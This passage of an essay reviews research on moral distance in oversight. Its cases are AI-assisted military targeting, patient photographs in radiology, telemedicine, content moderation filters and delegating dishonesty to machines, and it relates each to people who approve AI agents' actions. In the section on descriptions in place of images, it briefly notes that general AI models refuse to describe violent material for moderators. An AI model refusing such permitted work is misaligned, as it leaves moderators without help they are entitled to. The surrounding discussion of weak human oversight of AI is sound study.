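In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) defines a moral buffer as a form of psychological distancing that lets people separate themselves ethically from their actions. A computer system may weaken its user's sense of being the one who acts, and the problem is worse if the user treats the interface as a legitimate authority. Such an interface resembles both the wall that hid the victim in Milgram's experiments and the experimenter who told participants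 to continue.

Moral buffering is a version of the direct link. Cummings presents moral buffers as a possibility that designers should guard against but does not measure how much they change decisions.

Her paper also discusses the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian passenger airliner in 1988, killing everyone aboard. She writes that investigators found nothing wrong with the hardware or software and blamed an inadequate and overly complex display. But the crew believed a hostile military aircraft was approaching, so the case illustrates the danger of confusing displays better than moral distancing.

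Machine-generated target lists combine several of these dangers. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. Abraham also reported that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine targets independently.

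If the officer's account is accurate, a false belief about the error rate may not explain his approvals. He may have given little weight to the people the system had wrongly marked. But his superiors may have decided that a 10% error rate was acceptable, which would have left him little room to act on his own view. He may also have approved targets without finding out what harm to expect, since nobody can learn much about a person in 20 seconds.

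Lists like this are more abstract than drone video, and people also review them differently. The drone crews Lee describes might spend weeks on one person and help establish who he is, whereas someone who approves a list handles many people quickly, after a machine has selected them. Any of these differences could make approval easier. Most AI oversight resembles the list in all these respects, so the distress of drone crews offers little reassurance about people who approve an agent's actions.

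### Maven and the school in Minab

The most prominent recent case is the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. US forces used Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir that helps military staff find and select targets. Newsweek's November 2026 article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

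A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that is not how long people spent on each one. Fifty teams working in parallel around the clock would have had 72 minutes per target, and staff may have prepared many of the targets before the war. The pace alone doesn't show how carefully people checked the targets, though it is a reason to ask.

Press reports citing US officials give three explanations for the school strike, each of which would be a different failure: outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. If the intelligence was outdated, reviewers might not have known that children were there. An ignored warning could mean that someone gave the harm too little weight, that the warning never reached the right person, or that nobody believed it. Over-reliance on AI suggests automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking,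 which can affect even people who care a great deal about the victims.

Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

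The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, 2026. Without them, it is unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target, what the people who approved the strike saw, how long they looked, or whether anyone had recent images that would have shown a school. If the reviewers believed they were approving a strike on a military site, greater concern for children could have helped only by prompting someone to check.

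## Remote medicine: patient photographs and consultations at a distance

A radiologist can spend a day judging scans of people she never meets. Her work resembles an AI overseer's more than a drone crew's does, because she deals with many strangers quickly and learns about each mainly from a screen. Hospitals also record what clinicians decide, so researchers can study their decisions as well as their feelings.

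### Eighty-one scans read twice

Yehonatan Turner, a radiology resident in Jerusalem, noticed that he approached ultrasound exams differently from CT scans, because he saw the ultrasound patients in person. He wanted a way to treat each CT scan as unique, according to *Patient photos personalize imaging exams, affect radiologists’ approach to reading* (Ma, 2008). He and his colleague Irith Hadas-Halpern tried adding a photograph of the patient to the file.

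People usually cite the version of this study in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Patient Photos Spur Radiologist Empathy and Eye for Detail* (2008). In that version, 318 patients let staff photograph them before a CT scan, and the picture appeared whenever a radiologist opened the file. All 15 radiologists said they felt more empathy for the patients. Three months later, they unknowingly reread 81 of the scans without the photographs. These scans contained incidental findings, which are abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan, such as a kidney cyst in someone with suspected appendicitis. The radiologists' second reports omitted about 80% of the incidental findings they had reported the first time.

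That figure overstates the effect because of how the researchers chose the scans. Digital Health's *Patient pictures improve radiologist's care* explains that the 81 scans were ones in which radiologists had already spotted something with the picture present. Suppose that radiologists mention a harmless-looking cyst half the time, whether or not they see a photograph. If a researcher collects only the reports that mention one and has the same scans read again, the second readings will leave out half of the cysts, even though the photograph had no effect. If radiologists mention such cysts one time in five, the second readings will leave out 80%. The sample also could not include any finding that a radiologist overlooked with the photograph but would have caught without it.

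A low reporting rate for incidental findings is plausible. In NBC News' *Patient photos help docs read CT scans better*, Hadas-Halpern said, "We look but we don't always report", particularly when a finding seems unlikely to affect the patient.

The accounts of the study also disagree about what the researchers did:

| Account | Patients | Scans read twice | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference abstract | 267 | 30 | With a photograph, then without |
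| Press release | 318 | 81 | With a photograph, then without |
| AuntMinnie's report | Not given | 96 | Photograph first, photograph second, or no photograph |
| Ma's report | 315 | Not given | The same three groups |

In their abstract, *The Effects of Including a Patient's Photograph to the Radiographic Examination*, Turner and Hadas-Halpern (2008) also give a figure of 80% and call for larger samples. RSNA warned that researchers often update their data right up to the meeting. That might explain the different totals, but it would not explain the change from one comparison to three groups.

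The three-group version is much better evidence. In AuntMinnie's *Pictures add a lot of words to radiologists' reports* (2008), Turner randomly assigned 96 scans to three groups. Radiologists read 32 scans with a photograph and then, three months later, without one. They read 38 in the opposite order, and 26 without a photograph both times. This design avoids the selection problem if scans were included regardless of what anyone had reported.

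Reports averaged about 59 words with a photograph and 46 without. Radiologists noted an average of 4.01 incidental findings with a photograph and 2.74 without, so removing the photograph reduced the number by about 32%, not 80%. According to Ma, the control group showed no consistent pattern, which is some evidence that the second reading wasn't more or less thorough than the first. However, 26 scans are too few to rule out a modest change.

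AuntMinnie also reports an "average" of ten recommendations with a photograph and three without in one group, and seven with and one without in the other. A report of about 55 words is too short to contain ten recommendations, so these are probably totals. If so, there were 17 recommendations with a photograph and four without, across 70 scans.

According to the Daily Herald's *Should the radiologist see your face, too?*, outside radiologists suggested that the effect came from novelty and would fade once photographs became routine. Radiologists who saw a photograph may also have realised that the scan belonged to a study and written a fuller report for that reason. The Daily Herald reported that Turner had not yet submitted the study to a journal. No full publication appears to have followed, so nobody outside the team can check which account of the design is right.

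If photographs do lead to fuller reports, the reason may be the medical information in them rather than concern for the patient. Turner's radiologists said that some of the pictures showed suffering or physical signs of disease. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* (Tridandapani, Bhatti and colleagues, 2019) describes a picture of an ulcer on a diabetic man's third toe, which showed the radiologist where to look for a bone infection. Another picture showed a lump in a patient's neck that was not obvious on the X-ray.

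Hadas-Halpern's remark about looking but not reporting suggests something more like a change in harm weight (w). A radiologist who sees the same cyst both times but mentions it only after seeing the patient's face has changed her view of what is worth reporting, not her belief about what is in the scan. But Hadas-Halpern also said that photographs made the doctors look more carefully, which could also explain the difference. *Impact of Patient Photographs on Radiologists' Visual Search of Chest Radiographs* (2016) casts some doubt on that explanation. In this eye-tracking study, ten radiologists spent less time looking at the X-ray itself when a photograph was beside it and took no longer overall. The study used chest X-rays, so the result may not apply to CT scans like Hadas-Halpern's.

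### Fewer recommendations with a photograph

A much larger study found the opposite for recommendations. Guenette and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Photograph Association With Radiologist Recommendations for Additional Imaging*, analysed 60,543 reports on head and neck CT and MRI scans from several institutions in one health system. The patient's electronic record included a photograph in 18% of cases. Radiologists recommended further imaging in 7.5% of all reports, and the odds of a recommendation were 15% lower when there was a photograph (95% interval 7% to 23% lower). This corresponds to recommendations in roughly 6.6% of reports with a photograph and 7.7% of those without, or 11 fewer per 1,000 reports.

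A drop in recommendations for further imaging looks like less caution only if another scan is the cautious choice. A radiologist who recommends nothing may miss a tumour. But a radiologist replying to Turner in Diagnostic Imaging's *Will patient pics improve or harm interpretation quality* argued that another scan may expose a healthy person to radiation, expense, weeks of worry and perhaps a biopsy. Since either choice can harm the patient, a photograph that made a radiologist care more about her could make the radiologist more or less likely to recommend a scan.

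Some recommendations for further imaging are probably unnecessary. AuntMinnie's *Order variation high among rads for CT, MRI head and neck imaging* describes earlier work in which Guenette's team found that radiologists differ widely in how often they recommend further imaging and have few guidelines to follow. If the photograph mainly led radiologists to make fewer marginal recommendations, patients may have been better off.

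However, the doctors who receive these recommendations usually agree with them. *How often radiologists, physicians agree on follow-up imaging*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports agreement with 88.6% of 9,406 recommendations, which leaves 11.4% in dispute. The photograph was associated with about 14% fewer recommendations. If the same rate of agreement applied to head and neck scans, that 14% would include a few recommendations that the other doctors agreed with, even if it also included every disputed one. The comparison is rough because the true reduction could be as small as 6% or 7%, and because two doctors can agree on a useless scan.

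The photographs also may not have caused the reduction. Patients with a photograph on file may have a longer history at the hospital, including older scans that let a radiologist see that a lump hasn't changed in years. Guenette and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, race, medical complexity and neighbourhood deprivation, and their model accounted for differences between patients and between radiologists. But most patients had only one report, so few could be compared with themselves before and after a photograph was added. Even those patients would have had a longer medical history by the later scan.

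Guenette and colleagues suggest that a patient's photograph makes the encounter more personal. According to Radiology Business' *Does placing a patient’s photograph in the EHR influence radiologist behavior?*, they think it may make the radiologist's decision "more subject to personal feelings". They don't know whether this helps or harms patients.

A doctor's feelings about a patient's face can include prejudice. The Daily Herald retells the case of a Black girl whose doctors failed for years to explain her cough and fever. When she was eight, a radiologist who had never met her looked at her chest X-ray and asked, "Who's the kid with CF?" She had cystic fibrosis, which doctors usually diagnose by the age of two. The radiologist's distance from her may have helped in recognizing it. Guenette and colleagues found no clear evidence that the effect of a photograph depended on the patient's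 race, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

### Scans and orders for the wrong patient

There is much stronger evidence that photographs help catch a different mistake, in which staff file a scan or enter an order under the wrong person's name. In *Minimizing Patient Misidentification Errors in Radiology with Digital Photographs* (Tridandapani, 2012), radiologists compared pairs of chest X-rays, one recent and one older. Ten of them did not know that some pairs came from two different people. Tridandapani and colleagues summarise three experiments with simulated errors like these, in which photographs raised the detection rate from 12.5% to 64%, from 0% to 94.4%, and from 31% to 77%. *A Multi-observer Study of the Effect of Including Point-of-care Patient Photographs* (Bhatti, 2013) found an increase from 29% to 82% among 87 radiologists.

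These effects are far larger than those in the research on identified victims, probably because the photographs give radiologists direct evidence of a mismatch. If the two pictures show different women, a radiologist can see that the X-rays don't belong together without feeling anything for either woman.

Errors are rarer in real hospitals, so researchers need very large numbers of orders to study them. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, examined 2.6 million orders for tests, drugs and nursing care in a Boston emergency department. They counted how often a clinician cancelled an order within ten minutes and, within the next ten, entered the same order for another patient. This happened 133 times per 100,000 orders when the record displayed the patient's photograph and 186 times when it didn't.

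After adjustment for other differences, the odds of an order going into the wrong patient's record were 43% lower with a photograph. Because one mix-up can put several orders in the wrong record, Salmasian and colleagues also counted sessions of consecutive orders for one patient, and found that the odds of an error were 35% lower. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found the odds 40% lower in a group of children's hospitals, as reported in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*.

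Neither study assigned photographs at random, and this measure counts only the errors that clinicians notice within minutes. But a photograph is unlikely to make clinicians worse at noticing a mix-up, so the lower counts probably mean fewer mistakes.

A patient's photograph can reduce errors without interrupting the clinician. *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a comparison between showing no photograph and showing one in a banner, in a pop-up that the clinician had to click, or in both. All three displays reduced wrong-patient orders, and the banner did about as well as the pop-up.

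Patient photographs can help radiologists only if they look at them. At Emory University Hospital in Atlanta, a camera on the X-ray machine photographed patients automatically, but the photographs came after the X-rays and radiologists could skip them. Tridandapani and colleagues describe a case in which staff filed one woman's abdominal X-ray under another woman's name. The radiologist who read it never opened the photograph and missed the mistake. A resident noticed it six days later when comparing the photographs from two examinations.

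Some staff at Emory also resisted the cameras. Wick, Tridandapani and colleagues (2023) report in *Lessons Learned in Change Management in Deploying Novel Informatics Solutions* that a few technologists pushed the camera's trigger aside or unplugged the camera. They worried about patients' privacy and dignity, and about whether the hospital was using the system to monitor staff.

The practice manager's 20 bad merges are also mix-ups between patients. Photographs of both people could show her that two records don't belong together, which would correct her error rate (p) without changing her harm weight.

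### Consultations by telephone and video

In a remote consultation, the clinician is further from the patient and cannot examine her in person. Remote clinicians might order fewer tests because distance lowers their concern, or because the laboratory is no longer nearby.

*Test Ordering and Completion During Virtual vs In-Person Annual Visits* (Ganguli, Daley and colleagues, 2026) is one of the best comparisons because it matched remote and in-person check-ups by the same clinician in the same year. It covered 3,887 virtual visits and 18,660 in-person ones at a large health system in New England. Clinicians ordered an average of 2.6 tests at virtual visits and 3.3 in person.

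| Kind of test | Change in orders at virtual visits | Change in completion of ordered tests |
|---|---|---|
| High-value (guidelines recommend it for that patient) | −14.3% | −13.1% |
| Low-value (little benefit for that patient) | −19.3% | −17.3% |
| Laboratory tests available on site | −18.5% | −16.3% |
| Tests that need a separate appointment | −11.6% | −6.2% |

Clinicians cut low-value tests somewhat more than high-value ones, so they didn't simply care less about everything. Patients decide whether to complete a test, and a video call doesn't distance them from their own bodies, yet they skipped tests at nearly the same rate as clinicians failed to order them. The obvious explanation is inconvenience, which also fits the larger drop for tests that patients could have had before leaving the building at an in-person visit.

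Inconvenience is a weaker explanation for the 11.6% drop in orders for tests like mammograms and bowel cancer screening, because these usually need separate arrangements whether the visit is virtual or in person. Lower concern could have contributed to the drop, but so could differences between patients. Only 1% of all check-ups were virtual, and the people who chose them may have been less willing to have tests. Ganguli and colleagues could not measure that willingness.

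Antibiotics provide a clearer case of missing information. Ray, Wittman and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Telemedicine vs In-Person Antibiotic Prescribing for Pediatric Respiratory Tract Infections*, compared 11,482 remote visits with 438,148 in-person ones at 694 US primary care practices. After weighting the two groups to make the children similar, they found that clinicians prescribed antibiotics at 34.6% of remote visits and 46.8% of in-person visits. The diagnoses differed too:

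| Diagnosis | Remote | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Middle ear infection | 11.0% | 26.3% |
| Strep throat | 7.3% | 13.2% |
| Bacterial sinusitis | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| Viral infection | 66.9% | 55.6% |

Doctors normally diagnose an ear infection by looking at the eardrum and strep throat by taking a swab, and both are difficult over a video link. They can diagnose sinusitis largely from what a parent tells them. The lack of an examination could therefore triple one diagnosis while more than halving another, which a general loss of concern should not do.

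For a given diagnosis, clinicians also followed treatment guidelines about equally often, at 85.5% of remote visits and 86.2% of in-person ones. This suggests that distance changed what they believed about patients more than how they acted on those beliefs. That isn't certain, because a doctor who has already decided to prescribe an antibiotic can choose a diagnosis that justifies it, and some of the extra sinusitis diagnoses may have been made this way.

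Fewer antibiotics could mean less treatment of dangerous infections or less overtreatment of harmless ones. Children seen remotely were no more likely to receive antibiotics between three and 14 days after the visit. More of them came back within two weeks (14.5% against 8.6%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Casey, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Health Care Utilization With Telemedicine and In-Person Visits in Pediatric Primary Care*, found a similar pattern across 782,596 children's appointments. Remote visits led to less prescribing and fewer tests, with somewhat more in-person follow-up and slightly more emergency visits, but no significant difference in hospital admissions. Clinicians may have handled their uncertainty cautiously, partly by seeing the child again.

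Doctors sometimes prescribe more at a distance. *Telemedicine interventions for improving antibiotic stewardship and prescribing*, a 2025 review, includes a study in which adults received antibiotics at 52% of remote consultations and 42% of face-to-face ones, and three that found lower rates at a distance. Ray and colleagues cite earlier research in which commercial telemedicine companies prescribed more antibiotics to children than ordinary clinics did, and followed guidelines less often. A company's doctor and a family's usual doctor can be equally far from the child during a video call, so physical distance can't explain why they prescribe differently. The usual doctor may know the child, have her records, and be able to see her the next day.

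The most serious failures come from a British study, *Patient safety in remote primary care encounters* (Payne, Clarke and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 95 safety incidents, drawn mostly from complaints and settled legal claims. Almost all involved telephone calls. The causes included poor information gathering, limited assessment and poor rapport, and the results included delayed referrals and missed diagnoses. In one case, a woman who was short of breath and had a racing heart called her doctor's surgery six weeks after a caesarean. Staff told her to get a COVID test, and the next day she died of a blood clot in the lung. The surgery concluded that somebody would have measured her oxygen level if she had been seen in person, which might have raised suspicion.

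That case is a failure of information, but another looks more like an effect of contact. A woman in her 70s rang with sudden breathlessness, and the receptionist promised to put her on the doctor's list for an emergency call. A patient in the waiting room then distracted the receptionist, who never added her, and the woman died at home that afternoon. The patient in the waiting room could demand attention in a way the caller could not once she had hung up, though nothing suggests that the receptionist cared less about the caller.

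Payne and colleagues altered the details of each case to protect the people involved. They selected cases in which something had gone wrong, so the incidents can't show that remote care is more dangerous than in-person care. They describe such incidents as extremely rare.

### Designs that separate concern from information

On this evidence, remote clinicians are mainly less informed. Whether they also care less is hard to tell from medical records, because moving a consultation to a screen changes the distance, the examination and the convenience together. Other designs isolate some of these:

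| Design | What stays the same | What differs | What a difference could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote and in-person visits, matched by clinician | The clinician | Distance, examination, convenience, often the patients | The combined effect |
| One patient seen both ways | The patient | Distance, examination, usually the doctor | Mostly lost information |
| Telephone or video | Physical distance | What each person sees of the other | Information and visual contact |
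| One case file, with the patient described as near or far | The medical facts | Stated distance | Lower concern, if estimates of risk match |

*Diagnostic Concordance of Telemedicine as Compared With Face-to-Face Care* used the second design in rural India. Each patient saw one doctor in person and another remotely, 30 to 90 minutes apart and in random order, and neither doctor knew the other's conclusions. A health worker at the clinic recorded the patient's history and examination findings and sent them to the remote doctor, which reduced the difference in what the two doctors knew. If doctors in such a trial reached the same diagnoses but the remote ones consistently chose less careful treatment, lower concern for the patient would become a more plausible explanation.

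Comparing telephone with video consultations holds physical distance constant. In *Comparing the safety and quality of video versus telephone telehealth*, a trial protocol from September 2026, Australian researchers plan to have actors play doctors and discuss a fictional drug with members of the public by telephone or video. The trial can show whether video makes a consultation safer, but not whether it makes doctors more concerned about patients, since the doctors are actors.

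The fourth design comes closest to isolating the weight given to harm. The nurse experiment with the near and distant hospitals was similar. Clinicians would read identical files on a patient who was either down the corridor or in another city, and estimate the chance of serious illness before choosing a treatment. The file would also have to list who else was looking after her.

Studies of patient photographs need a similar control. Researchers could randomly show radiologists the patient's face, a picture of the scanner, or no picture. The scanner picture would be as novel as the face and would make it as clear that the scan was part of a study. If the patient's photograph was taken before the illness, it would also reveal little about their current condition, so any extra care the radiologists took would more likely come from concern for the patient.

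## Content moderation: distance added to protect the reviewer

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. They see harmful material directly, and their employers worry that they see too much of it. Some employers therefore add distance. Facebook, for example, lets moderators blur images or turn them grey. If hiding detail makes people give harm less weight, these tools should lead moderators to leave more harmful material up.

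### Seconds per item

A moderator works through a queue of posts that users or software have flagged. For each post, she decides whether it breaks a rule, such as those on torture or hate speech, and if so, which one. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht et al., 2026) cites figures of roughly 700 to 2,000 items a day, less than 30 seconds for each, and a target of 98% accuracy. A former Facebook moderator quoted in RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) said moderators have to watch a disturbing video to the end and work out exactly where it breaks a policy.

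A moderator can err by leaving harmful material up or by taking harmless material down. A moderator who had stopped caring about harm would leave more harmful material up but wouldn't take more harmless material down, so a single accuracy score can't reveal a change in harm weight (w).

A moderator may watch every second of a beheading without seeing what her decision will do, because she never meets the teenager who would come across the video if she left it up. The people who wrote the platform's policy have also done most of the weighing for her. They decided that footage of torture must be removed, so she only has to recognise torture. Her own harm weight matters mainly in borderline cases, such as a picture of a knife at someone's neck with no visible wound. The practice manager has no such policy and has to weigh the merge herself.

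### Blurred and grey images

In *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018) asked how little of an image a reviewer can see and still identify it correctly. The first evaluation was *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019), which changed the images in Google's live review queues. After two weeks of ordinary images, 76 moderators saw greyscale images and 37 saw blurred ones for another two weeks. Positive mood improved with greyscale and worsened with blur, which moderators found frustrating. Negative mood didn't change measurably in either group. Everyone saw the ordinary images first, so expectations or the passage of time could explain some of the changes in mood.

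Later papers disagree about whether accuracy fell in the Google study. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the study as finding no loss of performance. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) cites it as evidence that blur reduces accuracy, but adds that moderators using greyscale still flagged the most violent images effectively. Neither paper reports which kind of mistake changed.

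Das and colleagues ran an experiment in which online crowd workers each sorted nine images into categories such as nudity, graphic violence and safe content. Some workers saw the images with a fixed blur. Others could reduce a strong blur with a slider, click to reveal a patch permanently, or hover over a patch to reveal it temporarily.

| Interface | Accuracy compared with no blur | Workers who said the job would leave them emotionally drained |
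|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Strong blur with slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to reveal | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to reveal | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

Hovering gave workers about as much relief as the strong fixed blur, without the loss of accuracy. None of the designs significantly affected speed. However, judging by the percentages, each group had only about 30 to 40 people, and nine images are a tiny fraction of what a moderator reviews in a day.

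The accuracy scores don't show which way the errors went. A worker who classified a bloody image as nudity was marked wrong, even though a platform might remove the image either way. Das and colleagues also asked whether each image should be allowed on Facebook, which could have shown the direction of the errors, but they report no results for that question.

Lewitzka and colleagues ran a larger test and found no benefit to wellbeing. They randomly assigned 309 American crowd workers to see 32 images unaltered, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. Mood and anxiety worsened about equally in all three groups. The groups also reported similar numbers of unwanted memories of the images while reading science articles afterwards.

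Blurring the images also did not make people feel more distant from the scenes. Participants rated how physically present they felt in the scenes on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.00 for ordinary images and 2.22 for blurred ones, a difference that was not significant and was in the direction opposite to the one expected. People who saw blurred images reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the missing details.

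In a second experiment, 365 people chose how to view the images. Seventy percent chose ordinary images, and half of those said they wanted to judge accurately. The people who chose blur or greyscale did no better emotionally than the others, though most of them believed the filter had softened the impact.

Accuracy looked almost identical in every format. In the first experiment, people caught an average of 13.56 of 14 clear violations with ordinary images, 13.45 with blur and 13.43 with greyscale. But the design made a difference hard to find. Lewitzka and colleagues had picked images that earlier participants judged similarly in all formats, and they excluded anyone who missed more than three of the 14 violations. They also excluded anyone who misjudged any of eight harmless images, so the experiment can't show whether blur leads people to take harmless material down. Their accuracy check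 left out ten borderline images, where a drop in the weight people gave to harm would be most likely to show.

The two teams' results may differ because they blurred the images differently. Lewitzka and colleagues used a blur light enough for people to recognise the images. A blur this light may not protect anyone, and a fixed blur strong enough to protect moderators may hide what they need to see.

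*Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* tested six techniques on people reviewing videos. Turning the footage into a cartoon reduced negative emotions. Mixing in pleasant videos also reduced them, without altering the footage under review.

### Softer words for hate speech

Blurring doesn't help with text, because the harm lies in the meaning. Park and colleagues instead used a grey box to hide which group a comment attacked, or an AI model to replace offensive phrases with milder ones. They asked 80 people, 11 of whom had moderated an online community, to judge 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the original comments, one saw only the grey boxes, one saw only the milder phrases, and one saw both changes but could click to reveal the original words.

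Park and colleagues report accuracy and the share of hateful comments that people deleted. Together, these imply roughly the following averages:

| What participants saw | Hateful comments left up (of 50) | Harmless comments deleted (of 50) | Minutes for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 19 | 2 | 18.1 |
| Attacked group hidden | 23 | 2 | 18.1 |
| Milder wording | 16.5 | 3.5 | 26.1 |
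| Both changes, originals a click away | 14.5 | 6.5 | 25.2 |

Hiding the attacked group shifted errors towards leaving hate speech up, and the milder wording shifted them towards deleting too much, but none of these differences in accuracy or deletion was statistically significant. With 20 people in each condition, the true effect of hiding the attacked group could be anywhere from five fewer hateful comments left online to about 13 more.

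The grey box should be tested in a larger study, because an approval screen that doesn't mention the people affected hides them in a similar way. But whether a comment counts as hate speech depends partly on whom it attacks, so the study would need to account for the possibility that people who can't see the target are missing information rather than caring less.

All three altered versions made hateful comments seem less severe. On a five-point scale, people rated the originals 3.94 on average and the altered versions between 3.56 and 3.66. The lower ratings might mean that people gave the harm less weight, but those who read milder wording may simply have rated the words in front of them, and they did not delete fewer hateful comments. They spent about 15 seconds on each comment instead of 11, and the extra time may have helped them. At 700 comments a day, it would add almost an hour to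 a moderator's shift.

The changes didn't protect people's mood or reduce their fatigue, although three quarters of those who saw only the milder wording felt it had protected them. As with the blurred images, people's sense that a tool had helped them didn't reliably match its measured effect.

### Descriptions in place of images

A written description could spare moderators from seeing the image. *UNIVID* (2026) presents an AI system that turns videos into captions, partly so that human reviewers have readable evidence of a violation instead of an unexplained score. It notes that general-purpose models often refuse to describe violent or sexual material because of their safety training, so a moderator who relied on one could be left without a description when she needed it. To deal with this, the developers trained their system on detailed moderation policies and built a test of how many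 violations its captions capture.

That test measures the quality of the captions but not the decisions people make after reading them. The closest evidence on people comes from *Content moderation assistance through image caption generation*, in which AI captions cut the time moderators took to approve or reject photographs from a scavenger hunt game by 13%. Those photographs were presumably mild, so the result provides little evidence about whether captions protect moderators. No published experiment appears to have compared moderators who read AI descriptions in place of disturbing images with moderators who saw the images.

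Such an experiment would come close to directly testing AI oversight, because overseers of agents already work from descriptions. It would also expose a danger that blurring doesn't pose. Moderators can see that a blurred picture hides something, so they know to hover over it, but a fluent caption looks complete even when it leaves out a weapon.

### Distress and dulled reactions

Recent surveys consistently show that many moderators are distressed, but the proportion depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors and 19 in the United States. In both groups, about 26% scored high enough on a questionnaire to suggest PTSD. The questionnaire flagged five of the 19 American moderators, but trained interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one. The interviewers found a current mood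 disorder in three of the 19, compared with none of 26 data labellers and technical support workers.

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company, so their results depend less on who chose to answer. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, compared with 35% in an earlier anonymous survey. Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. But half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

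Like the surveys of drone crews, these studies measure wellbeing rather than the quality of decisions, so they can't show whether distressed moderators make more mistakes, or what kind they make.

Evidence that exposure dulls people's reactions comes mostly from moderators' own accounts. Spence and DeMarco cite research in which moderators reported cynicism, desensitisation and detachment. *When Testing AI Tests Us* applies lessons from moderation to people who test AI systems by provoking harmful behaviour. It describes emotional desensitisation as a way of coping that seems to develop naturally. Some detachment may be necessary to stay in the job.

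Repeated exposure can also persuade people. One participant in the hate speech experiment read so many attacks on some baseball players that she began to wonder, "Did they really do something wrong?" RMIT reports that what some former moderators at one firm read pushed them towards extreme views. Persuasion differs from desensitization, in which a moderator still finds a post hateful but no longer reacts to it.

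In *Awe versus aww*, more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented posts, and those who had done the work for longer had stronger negative reactions. This complicates the idea that moderators simply go numb, because steady numbing should have weakened the veterans' reactions. Still, a moderator can feel worse every year and also stop regarding ordinary insults as serious, and a measure of emotion won't detect that change in judgment.

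None of this research establishes that repeated exposure makes moderators' decisions worse. A platform could test this by putting the same borderline posts in a moderator's queue in her first month and again a year later. If she had become numb to harm, she would leave more harmful posts up and delete fewer harmless ones, whereas tiredness or carelessness should increase both kinds of mistake. The platform would also need to compare her with new moderators, in case its policies or the surrounding posts had changed.

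The moderators' experience is a reason not to make every approval in AI oversight as vivid as possible. Their distress is well documented, and protective tools have had mixed results. Dulled judgment is also a plausible risk, though it has not been demonstrated. Vivid detail does not always help with the decision, either. The practice manager could see that a merge is wrong from two different birth dates shown side by side. A photograph of a patient in intensive care after a medication error would upset her without helping her decide which records to keep apart, and by the fortieth request of the day she might have stopped looking at it.

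## Studies of people instructing and supervising AI

Unlike a content moderator, someone who uses an AI agent shapes what it does, first by instructing it and later by approving or stopping its actions. The best-known experiments on moral distance from AI study how people give instructions, and they show that people cheat more through a machine when they can keep their instructions vague. Experiments on reviewing an agent's actions are newer and mostly smaller. They usually measure whether people notice a bad action, which reveals little about how much weight people give to harm.

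### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to watch ten die rolls in private and report the results. (Nils Köbis also led the research on blurred faces.) Participants earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on, so anyone who rolled a 2 and reported a 6 gained four cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report for them. The first study had 597 participants:

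| How participants reported | What they did | Honest participants (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Entered each result | About 95% (90–98%) |
| Machine, explicit rules | Chose which number to report for each of the six outcomes | About 75% (67–81%) |
| Machine, training data | Picked an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% (43–60%) |
| Machine, goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% (8–19%) |

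In a second study, people in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever method they had, although Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate with the vaguer methods. Those who delegated were honest at almost the same rates as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest or being seen that way by others. Writing "if the die shows 1, report 6" spells out the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she only asked for a good result and that the machine decided how to get it. This self-justification is close to what Bandura calls moral disengagement.

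A machine did the reporting in all three machine groups, so its presence alone can't explain why honesty ranged from 75% to 15%. Vague instructions are a better explanation, although some people may not have considered a compromise among the dial's seven settings to be cheating. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the people with the dial cheated as much as they could, which is more than the 25% who cheated at all when they had to write rules.

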